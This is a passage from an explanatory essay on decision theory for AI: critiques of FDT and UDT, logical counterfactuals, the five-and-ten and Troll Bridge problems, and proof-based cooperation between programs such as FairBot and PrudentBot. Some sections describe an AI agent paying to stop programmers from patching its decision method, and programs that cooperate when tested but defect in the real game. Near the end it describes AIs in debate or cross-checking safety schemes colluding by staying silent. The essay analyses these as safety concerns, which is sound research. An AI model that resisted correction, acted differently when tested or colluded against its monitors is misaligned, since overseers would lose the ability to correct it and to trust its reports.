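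MacAskill suspects that part of the disagreement is about whether a decision theory is for evaluating acts or for evaluating the procedures that produce them, and finds that the case for FDT switches between the two. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the debate an impasse and suggests treating these theories as accounts of commitment. This fits the first two blackmail cases well, since even a CDT agent would commit itself in advance to refusing if it could. It fits retro blackmail less well, because there the CDT agent can commit itself but declines to.

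### Which programs are the same

The other main objection is that FDT does not specify when two things run the same algorithm. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. They compute the same thing if the sign means "positive" abroad, but different things if it means "negative". He thinks nothing in the machines themselves settles which. A predictor also might not run the agent's algorithm at all. She might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT would then seem to treat the link between her prediction and the agent's choice as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the reasons people give for taking one box have little to do with how the predictor works.

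Levinstein and Soares concede that a full version of FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms and an account of what would follow if a fixed function gave an output it does not give. They leave both to later work because, they say, the verdicts are clear in the cases they discuss. This is reasonable for retro blackmail, where the researcher has the program itself. That would not be reasonable if she had only a statistical profile of similar trading systems, and a real blackmailer might well have nothing more.

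### Doubts about never updating

An agent needs prior probabilities to choose a policy before it observes anything. For an AI, these would be the beliefs it started with, which its designers might have specified badly. After learning that the coin came up heads, an ordinary agent disregards tails, but an updateless agent keeps giving tails its initial weight, whatever evidence it sees. Designers could let the agent learn for a while before it stops updating, but someone would then have to decide when it had learned enough.

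Wei Dai has come to share some of the doubts. He wrote in 2023 that UDT had made decision theory more puzzling than ever, and that he was not sure it was on the right track. One of his worries was that UDT has no obvious place for selfishness, because its utility function is about how whole worlds run, while people seem to also wish that their own particular copy should do well.

Newer work has not agreed on a replacement for the standard theories. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) holds that neither CDT nor EDT accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), an analysis of the same problem, cites the FDT paper alongside the standard works on CDT.

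### An AI that is supposed to correct its own flaws

Retro blackmail suggests that getting a self-improving AI's goals right may not be enough, because the AI may not fix the rest of its design. An AI that finds an error in its arithmetic will want to fix it, since correct sums serve its goals better. But it has to judge any change to its decision method by using the method it already has, so a flaw in that method can lead it to reject the correction. The trading agent keeps its flaw for this reason, much as Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder because he judges the pill by his current values.

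The agent in the example is an idealization, since no real system evaluates every possible act with complete knowledge of the world. Soares and Fallenstein worry that practical systems that approximate this agent would be approximating the wrong thing. They conclude that designers have to supply a sound optimization target from the start, though they admit that nobody can yet state one in full. If designers left the AI to find the right decision theory itself, they would have to trust the theory it used to search.

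The programmers might instead install the patch themselves. But a CDT agent that expects retro blackmail, and is sure the stolen copy would avoid the patch, thinks the patch would cost it $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent would pay $49 million to stop the programmers.

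## An agent that reasons about its own program

In retro blackmail, an updateless agent refuses to pay because it compares what happens if its algorithm pays with what happens if it refuses. But the algorithm is a fixed program that will do only one of these things. If it is going to refuse, "the algorithm pays" is as false as "7 is even", and it is unclear what should follow from it. A logical counterfactual is a statement of what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give. UDT and FDT both depend on such statements, and researchers still have no satisfactory general account of them.

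In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the five-and-ten problem to introduce the difficulty. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but if it knows its own source code, it may take the $5 without making any logical error.

### Acts that will not happen

A deterministic program in a deterministic world will perform exactly one act, and a sufficiently accurate description of the world implies which one. An EDT agent values an act by the probabilities of its outcomes given that act, which requires dividing by the probability of the act. If the agent already knows that it will not take the $10, it has to divide zero by zero to calculate the value of taking it.

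A CDT agent avoids the division by setting the act from outside, but it needs a model in which the act is a single variable. In a computer, many transistors together produce the act. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that a model that leaves out the transistors will always identify the best act, since some acts might take so much computation that the machine overheats.

Demski and Garrabrant think a little uncertainty about its own actions often fails to help an agent, even though any real agent may have some because it cannot be certain of its hardware. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble when it reasons about that case. The uncertainty may also be of the wrong kind. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path, and would take the right-hand one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it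 imagines a damaged agent that would also do other harm. It goes left to avoid this, so it never learns whether the right-hand path was better.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that replaces probabilities with proofs. It treats the agent as a program A that returns a policy, and the whole world as a program E that contains A and returns an outcome. A standard programming trick called quining lets a program refer to its own source code, so A can reason about both programs. Given a list of possible outcomes and a list of policies, proof-based UDT works as follows:

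1. Start with the best outcome on the list.
2. For each policy in turn, check whether Peano arithmetic proves "if A returns this policy, then E returns this outcome".
3. If it does, return that policy and stop.
4. If no policy passes, move to the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
5. If no outcome is left, return the policy that comes first in alphabetical order.

In retro blackmail, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are Pay and Refuse. The algorithm begins with 0. If A pays, the researcher's copy of A pays too and she releases the virus, so there is no proof that paying leads to 0. If A refuses, the copy refuses too and she releases nothing. Arithmetic can prove from the two programs that refusing leads to 0, so the algorithm returns Refuse.

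Nobody has to tell the algorithm where its copies are or which programs count as copies, because a proof about E has to account for them anyway. This partly answers the complaint that FDT doesn't define when two things run the same algorithm. But no computer could run the procedure, because checking whether a proof of any length exists requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best policy, which practical programs could then approximate. A more awkward limitation is that the algorithm has no basis for choosing when the outcome depends on chance and no policy provably leads to any particular result.

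### Taking the five dollars

The proofs concern statements of the form "if X, then Y". In logic, such a statement is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is therefore true of any agent that takes the $5 instead.

Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that chooses between $5 and $10, in a universe that is a program paying out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect the search to find no reason to take the $5.

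Let S be the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Therefore S is true.

This argument can be formalized in arithmetic, which can describe the code of both programs. Arithmetic therefore proves "if S is provable, then S", and by Löb's theorem it also proves S. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

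Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it leads to nothing, but that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Further thought does not help, because the proof contains no mistake.

The agent's search is limited, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem that tracks the length of proofs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists a basic open problem about such versions: if a proof of "if P is provable, then P" takes k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of P be? Levine is mainly interested in programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other, but a good bound would also help estimate how long this agent could search before it found the spurious proof.

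Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is a little rigged, since the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. They also consider an agent that accepts any proof about what the two acts pay and takes whichever act pays more. What it does depends on which proof it finds first. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that the agent gets whatever amount it takes in this universe. But a designer could rewrite the universe as an equivalent program that is much harder to analyse. An ordinary proof would then have to work through the extra complexity, while a spurious proof could bypass it and be barely longer than before.

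### Playing chicken with the universe

The usual repair is a rule that prevents the agent from proving in advance that it will reject a particular act. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some act, and if it finds one, it takes that act immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. If arithmetic proves only true statements, the agent will never find such a proof, because taking the act would make the proved statement false.

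Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem follows this rule, and suppose again that S is provable. Arithmetic then proves that taking the $10 leads to $0. It also proves, from the definition of the universe program, that taking the $10 leads to $10. Both can be true only if the agent does not take the $10, so arithmetic proves that too. Under the chicken rule, the agent then takes the $10 and receives $10, which makes S false. A proof of S therefore no longer guarantees that S is true, so the argument from Löb's theorem no longer works.

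Proof-based UDT has a similar protection built in when an agent uses it to choose its own policy. On the five-and-ten problem, it considers the $10 outcome first. Arithmetic could prove "if A takes the $5, E pays $10" only by proving that A does not take the $5. But given such a proof, the algorithm would take the $5 to get $10, contradicting what arithmetic had proved. So there is no such proof, and the algorithm returns the $10. Because it starts from the best outcome, a spurious proof would lead it to take an act, whereas the first agent rejected an act because of one.

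In 2014 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI research associate, argued that some agents need the chicken rule. MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarizes his result, which concerns agents that run a variant of UDT in a predictable universe and search for proofs in a simple order known to them. Benson-Tilsen gives an algorithm for predicting what these agents do, and it follows that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee that they behave optimally.

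The idea behind results of this kind is that if an agent does not play chicken with some act, this is provable in arithmetic from its code. A Löbian argument may then prove that the agent never takes the act. The argument does not depend on the act's utility, so it works equally well in a universe where that act has the highest utility. However, the agent must be able to prove what its acts lead to. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this may be impossible if other agents in its world are searching for proofs about what it will do.

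### A program that always outputs "Low"

The chicken rule relies on the agent's ability to refute a proof about itself. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a more general procedure that takes a description of any world and any agent in it and identifies the best policy available to that agent.

One counterexample to proof-based UDT is a program A whose only instruction is to output Low. The possible policies are High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that A does not output Med, so one can also prove "if A outputs Med, the outcome is worth 3", because its premise is false. Proof-based UDT may therefore return Med as A's best policy, although High is better. A outputs Low whatever the analysis concludes, so its behavior never contradicts the proof.

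Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program has to be before it counts as an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would be one. Even if the rock has no options and asking about its choices is meaningless, the problem remains, because an AI may also need to judge the choices of more complicated programs whose behaviour it can fully predict. The early hope of defining what an arbitrary program prefers runs into the same difficulty if preferring one thing means passing up another that the program could have had.

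### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* describes a problem that even agents with the chicken rule fail. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the formal version, crossing is worth +10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and −10 if inconsistent, and not crossing is worth 0.

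The agent looks for proofs of what each act leads to and takes the act with the highest proven payoff. This agent avoids the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. Let T be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose T is provable, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. By its own code, it crosses only if it has also proved a better payoff for crossing.
3. Arithmetic has then proved two different payoffs for a crossing that really takes place, so it is inconsistent.
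4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if T is provable, T is true. Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves T, and the agent stays where it is.

The agent's decision not to cross is understandable, because crossing is safe only if arithmetic is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that. But Demski is troubled that the agent is sure crossing would make the bridge explode, as if walking across could make arithmetic inconsistent.

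An agent that weighs probabilities also refuses to cross, even though it can consider the bridge very probably safe. Demski gives such an agent a probabilistic chicken rule, under which it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise it maximizes expected utility and stays put if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A similar Löbian argument leads the agent to value crossing at −10. Even if the explosion reduces utility by only a millionth of a unit and a safe crossing is still worth 10, the agent refuses to cross, because it has concluded that crossing would certainly bring the loss.

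Demski compares this with the smoking lesion problem, in which an EDT agent abstains from smoking because smoking would be evidence of a bad gene. Similarly, the agent here avoids crossing because crossing would be evidence of bad logic. In his view, proof-based decision theory resembles EDT because both evaluate an act by adding it to what the agent knows, as though the agent had observed it.

One reader of the essay thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player considering a move should work out its consequences without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the move might look mad only because he avoids it, and he might keep avoiding it for that reason. This seems right about chess,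 but it leaves open what the agent at the bridge should expect instead.

Another reader objected that the proof depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does by default. Demski answered that one can adjust the troll to match. He does not expect such trolls to be common, and he notes that a typical reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning, can cross the bridge if it starts out confident enough. He sees the problem mainly as a test for theories of counterfactuals. Designers of logical agents face a dilemma, because spurious proofs return if they drop the chicken rule, and the agent fails Troll Bridge if they keep it.

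### Changing one node in a graph

Graph-based UDT represents the world as a graph with causal and logical links. One node stands for the output of the agent's algorithm. To evaluate a policy, the agent sets that node to the policy, carries the change through the graph and calculates the expected utility. In the five-and-ten problem, setting the node to "take the $10" gives $10, whatever the agent actually does. For the program that always outputs Low, setting the node to High gives 3. People seem to do something similar when they imagine taking the other bill.

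The calculation is easy once someone has supplied the graph, but Soares and Fallenstein could not say how to construct one in general. A detailed model of the world consists of molecules, and the agent would have to find the algorithms in it. It would need to recognize its own algorithm even if it were disguised or written in another programming language. It would also need to account for programs that are not exact copies of its own. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the opponent's node should depend on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. Other programs may be correlated with the agent without ever referring to it, for example because they rely on a rough model of its behavior. The graph would have to show how each of these programs changes when the agent's output does.

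An agent could cross the troll's bridge if its graph had no link from its act to the consistency of arithmetic. To refuse the retro blackmailer, it needs a link from its act to the output of her stolen copy. Both are logical facts that the agent cannot physically influence, and a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to explain why the copy's output should change with the act when the consistency of arithmetic should not.

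Perhaps there are no correct logical counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who states the five-and-ten problem has already divided the world into an agent and a gap where a different agent could go, and that this division is most of the work of defining the counterfactuals. An agent inside the problem cannot observe that division. Still, they do not think that calling counterfactuals subjective removes the mystery, because people do somehow take the $10.

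Demski later defended a version of the subjective view in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). On this view, counterfactual beliefs are like probabilities, which can differ widely between reasonable people as long as they obey a few rules of coherence, such as that the probabilities of A and not-A add to 1. The argument at the troll's bridge then fails, because the value the agent assigns to crossing does not have to follow its proof that crossing implies something bad, so it can still cross. This makes Troll Bridge fairly easy, but the difficulty is then to find rules of coherence strict enough to exclude an agent that simply expects nothing from the $10.

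### What newer mathematics has added

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, specify a concrete proof system for programs that search for proofs of limited length about one another, and formalize it in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Where one of their results depends on an unsettled question about the length of proofs, they state that dependence in the theorem. Their work makes Löbian arguments more rigorous, but it does not offer a theory of logical counterfactuals.

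Others have started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses acts with high expected reward. It treats itself as outside the environment, so questions about its own program do not arise. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts its own acts and its observations with a single distribution. They test it on about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit back.

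Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of acts, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of digits it receives shrinks towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's probability for the same run never falls below a fixed positive number. These sequences are chosen to cause the failure, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one itself. With a standard correction that makes its probabilities add up to 1, joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment.

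Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a broader theory of agents that predict their own acts. These agents hold beliefs about whole universes that contain them, and they treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents, as EDT recommends. If an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth. Groups of such agents then approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs. But those beliefs include beliefs about acts the agent does not take, which can be wrong even if the agent accurately predicts what actually happens.

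### Mistakes about the acts an agent rejects

The agent that takes the $5 correctly expects to receive $5, and every sentence it has proved is true. Its only error is the value it gives to taking the $10, and because it never takes the $10, it never observes anything that would correct this value. A designer who compared the agent's predictions with what happened would find no errors. To detect the fault, the designer would have to examine how the agent evaluates the acts it rejects, or put a different agent in its place and see what taking the $10 pays.

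A common remedy in machine learning is to make the agent occasionally take each act at random, so that it gathers evidence about all of them. Demski and Garrabrant think this can give an agent realistic estimates if it meets similar problems often enough and cannot predict when it is about to experiment. But the agent then learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it acts that way as a rule. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. Stealing as a rare random experiment might go unforeseen or unpunished and seem profitable. If the agent's policy were to steal, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

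Experimenting does not get a logical agent across the troll's bridge either, since the troll counts crossing at random as crossing for a dumb reason. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes an agent that learns from experience and also revises its probabilities as it discovers new proofs, though he leaves out the formal argument for this case. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

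## Two programs that can read each other

The agent choosing between $5 and $10 had to reason only about its own program. The problem is harder when another agent is also reasoning about that program. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky described a form of this problem that he could not solve in general.

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each can predict the other. The first agent should cooperate only if the second will cooperate if and only if the first does. If the second would cooperate regardless, the first does better by defecting. The second agent needs the same condition, so each choice depends on how the other choice depends on it, and so on without end. Two agents in identical positions can end this regress because each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky had no method for agents in different positions. When somebody on the institute's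 summer programme asked for a piece of Friendly AI research that an outsider could take over, he said that problems of this kind were the only example he could think of.

Replacing the agents with computer programs makes the question exact. Two players each submit a program, which receives the other program's source code and outputs Cooperate or Defect. As before, each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The programs play only once, so reputation doesn't matter.

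### Cooperating only with copies

J. V. Howard and the economist Preston McAfee each found a solution in the 1980s. Their program compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits a different program instead faces defection and gets at most 1. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who arrived at the same program in 2004, called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so access to source code does not guarantee cooperation.

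Even a player who follows CDT has reason to submit a program like this, just as a CDT agent has reason to rewrite itself before it is copied. But if the CDT agent were itself the program, it would still defect.

Cooperation between exact copies is brittle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the two programs defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, which doesn't affect how it runs, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A designer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but then someone has to do all the reasoning about them beforehand.

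### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program would predict what its opponent will do. It could run the opponent's code, but if the opponent did the same, each would be simulating the other simulating it, and neither would finish. Barasz and colleagues instead study programs that search for proofs. The simplest of these, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

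When two FairBots meet, each one's move seems to depend on the other's, and mutual defection and mutual cooperation both look consistent with their code. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate, in a draft he did not publish. The proof does not require the two programs to be identical. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

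1. If A is provable, FairBot 2 finds the proof and cooperates. So □A → B.
2. If B is provable, FairBot 1 finds the proof and cooperates. So □B → A.
3. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable, and so is B.
4. By steps 1 and 2, B and A are then both true.
5. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. Arithmetic can prove this implication from the code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".

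Each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate. Neither has to work through the infinite regress. The agent that took the $5 also acted on a proof of a statement that its own action made true. Löb's theorem supplies the proof in both cases, but here it helps the FairBots.

The two FairBots can even reason from different axioms. One might add to Peano arithmetic the assumption that it is consistent, and the other the assumption that it is inconsistent. These two systems contradict each other, but the proof of "A and B" needs only the axioms they share, so the programs still cooperate.

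### Cooperation that the opponent has to earn

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. This falls short of Yudkowsky's condition, which was to cooperate only if the other side's cooperation depended on one's own. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if both of these hold:

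- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano arithmetic, with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector.

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to handle opponents like FairBot. To predict that FairBot will defect against an unconditional defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will find no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, and arithmetic cannot rule this out on its own because it cannot prove its own consistency. Without the stronger system, PrudentBot would not cooperate even with itself.

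The table gives the payoff to the program named at the left of each row.

| | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four opponents by checking how the opponent acts toward a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this general kind that checks only how its opponent acts toward it cannot cooperate with FairBot while defecting against an unconditional cooperator. Once FairBot's cooperation is provable, such a program cannot distinguish FairBot from the unconditional cooperator.

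Exploiting a program that always cooperates may seem unpleasant. Barasz and colleagues answer with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, with a small chance of starting an outbreak there, but it almost never does. These payoffs can form a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. The example is convincing for viruses, but a person who trusted an AI without being able to predict it could end up in the virus's position. Barasz and colleagues note that enough concern for the other party would change the payoffs, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The AI's goals would then have to protect the trusting person, since PrudentBot's way of choosing does not.

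No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector, so it defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot. More generally, if two programs of this kind ever behave differently, some third program will cooperate with one and defect against the other. The same difficulty arose in the dispute over whether FDT does better than its rivals. Barasz and colleagues think programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally but have not found a formal way to exclude them.

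### Programs with a limit on their search

Like proof-based UDT, FairBot as defined so far cannot run on a computer. Critch, a mathematician then at MIRI, limited its search to proofs of at most k symbols. If k is very small, no proof fits, and FairBot defects even against an unconditional cooperator. If k is very large, two FairBots cooperate, though one might expect them to defect because an endless regress could hardly fit into a finite number of symbols. Critch reports that he got this wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the question without a hint.

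They cooperate because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough:

Suppose arithmetic proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then arithmetic proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

For two FairBots, p(k) is the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k. The proof replaces the regress with a sentence that refers to itself, so it stays short even when k is enormous. Critch also covers programs that are not copies and have different limits. Any two programs cooperate if their limits are large enough and both are "fair" in his sense. A fair program cooperates whenever a proof that its opponent cooperates exists within its limit. That limit has to allow more symbols for opponents with longer code.

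Later statements of the theorem assume that a system can verify one of its own proofs with an amount of work proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove, for their own proof system, that the work is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in that length, which is a far weaker guarantee but enough. Proving this bound takes about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in their computer-checked formalization.

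PrudentBot is harder to make practical. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs with the right parameters, but this is not yet certain for a PrudentBot that uses the same limit k in both of its searches. To cooperate with a bounded FairBot, it must find a proof of at most k symbols that FairBot's search through k symbols will fail. Whether such a short proof exists is related to an open problem in logic about how many symbols a proof in arithmetic needs to show that no arithmetic proof up to a given length ends in a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues show that PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot if the short proofs exist, and that the programs defect if they do not. Giving the second search a much larger limit might avoid the difficulty, but would take more computing time.

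### Running the opponent

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that simulates its opponent without getting stuck. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating. Each earlier run then copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

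If ε is 0.01, the chain lasts 100 runs on average. A larger ε would shorten it but would also help defectors more, because the program cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε. The defector's expected payoff is 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, or 1.02 when ε is 0.01. Cooperating yields 2, so defecting gains nothing as long as ε is no more than ½.

This program also cooperates with FairBot. If arithmetic proves that the program will cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and the program copies it. The statement that the program cooperates is therefore true if provable, and Löb's theorem then implies that it is provable. PrudentBot as originally defined defects against the program, because the program sometimes cooperates with an unconditional defector. The two cooperate if PrudentBot requires only that its opponent defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ, for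 some θ no greater than 1 − ε. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself cooperates with none of these programs. People who had never agreed on a standard might well build different programs, so this compatibility is a more useful kind of robustness than still cooperating when a comment is added to the opponent's code.

Simulation also appears to need less computation than proof. A program that tries every string of symbols in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, reply that the theorem holds for any search order. If both FairBots happened to try the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. They admit that this trades flexibility for speed, since the right proof depends on the details of both programs. They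 conjecture that FairBots with a sensible search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and leave building them as an open problem.

### Outcomes that specialists did not expect

Critch and colleagues asked audiences totalling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two bounded FairBots would do against each other. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted that the programs would reach their search limits without finding a proof and would defect.

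They also studied the reverse of FairBot, which they call CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it, but two CUPODs with large enough limits defect against each other. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues think this could also happen to human institutions. Two organizations that cooperate only because neither understands the other well might start to defect once they open their records. They recommend that such organizations adopt a policy like FairBot's before becoming more transparent.

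Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues found the answer for their own proof system, which treats the symbols for Cooperate and Defect identically. Swapping the two symbols turns any proof into another proof of the same length and turns FairBot into CUPOD, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

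Another of their programs defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues set an easy exercise whose answer is that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every opponent. A proof that the program defects quickly yields a proof of the conditional, because the conditional's premise would be false. Finding a proof of the conditional makes the program defect, and Löb's theorem again shows that such a proof exists. The mistake, about an act that will not happen, is the same as in the five-and-ten problem. Three researchers who knew Löb's theorem well missed it in a program a few lines long, which is a good reason to have a computer check such results.

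### How far the results reach

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". One reason is that the theorems assume the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability. In practice, a player would need some assurance that the code it was shown was the code its opponent would run.

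The code also has to be simple enough to prove things about. If an opponent's code is too complicated for a proof of cooperation to fit within the limit, FairBot defects, even if the opponent was going to cooperate. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards designers for writing programs that others can verify. But someone who has the weights of a large neural network, and so its complete code, can still prove very little about how it will behave in a negotiation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) replaces proofs with language models that act as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies how language models play such games.

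Two programs can cooperate without being certain about each other. Critch and colleagues describe a FairBot that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and then cooperates with probability q. Two of these programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%. The agents also don't have to be theorem provers. Critch and colleagues think it is enough for them to represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they use. They expect any highly general reasoner to be able to do this. The argument also requires an agent to cooperate reliably once it has verified that both sides will. A line of code ensures this in FairBot, but a trained system might verify that both sides will cooperate and then not cooperate.

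According to Duclaux and colleagues, access to the other program makes no difference if each player can always replace its own program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently in the actual game. Neither program can then respond to what the other really does, so the only stable outcomes in which each player submits a single fixed program are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. This could easily happen if the players only test each other's programs on sample inputs, because a program that can tell a test from the real game can cooperate in the test and then defect in the game.

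The prisoner's dilemma is also an unusually simple game, with two moves and one obvious way to cooperate. Critch and colleagues add a third move, Encroach, which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. They leave open how to build a bounded program that aims for mutual cooperation, falls back on mutual defection, and encroaches only if both fail. This is difficult because the second search has to depend on the failure of the first. In games with several cooperative outcomes, programs like FairBot need a way to agree on one, and the theorems do not determine how they should divide the gains.

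A harsher criticism is that these are toy problems. MIRI's researchers defined a class of agents that almost nobody else studied, and it is easy to prove new theorems about objects one has just invented. This is a good reason not to read much into the number of results. The criticism applies less to the underlying question, which economists had asked in the 1980s, before there was any research on Friendly AI. Critch defends simple cases by comparing them with the small games that Thomas Schelling analysed before he turned to nuclear deterrence. But Schelling's games were simplified versions of an existing conflict between states, and it is still unclear whether FairBot is a simplified version of any real AI system.

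### Cooperation that humans might not want

The theorems apply equally to cooperation that benefits people and collusion against them. Some safety methods have one AI check another's work or argue against it in front of a human judge. Duclaux and colleagues point out that such a method can put the two AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each may gain by reporting the other but both would gain more if neither did. The method works only if the AIs "defect" by reporting, but two FairBots would cooperate by staying silent.

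To see how much the AIs would have to know about each other, Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD and the two unconditional programs. Programs that earned more became more common over time. When every program could identify its opponent exactly, all the simulated populations ended in full cooperation.

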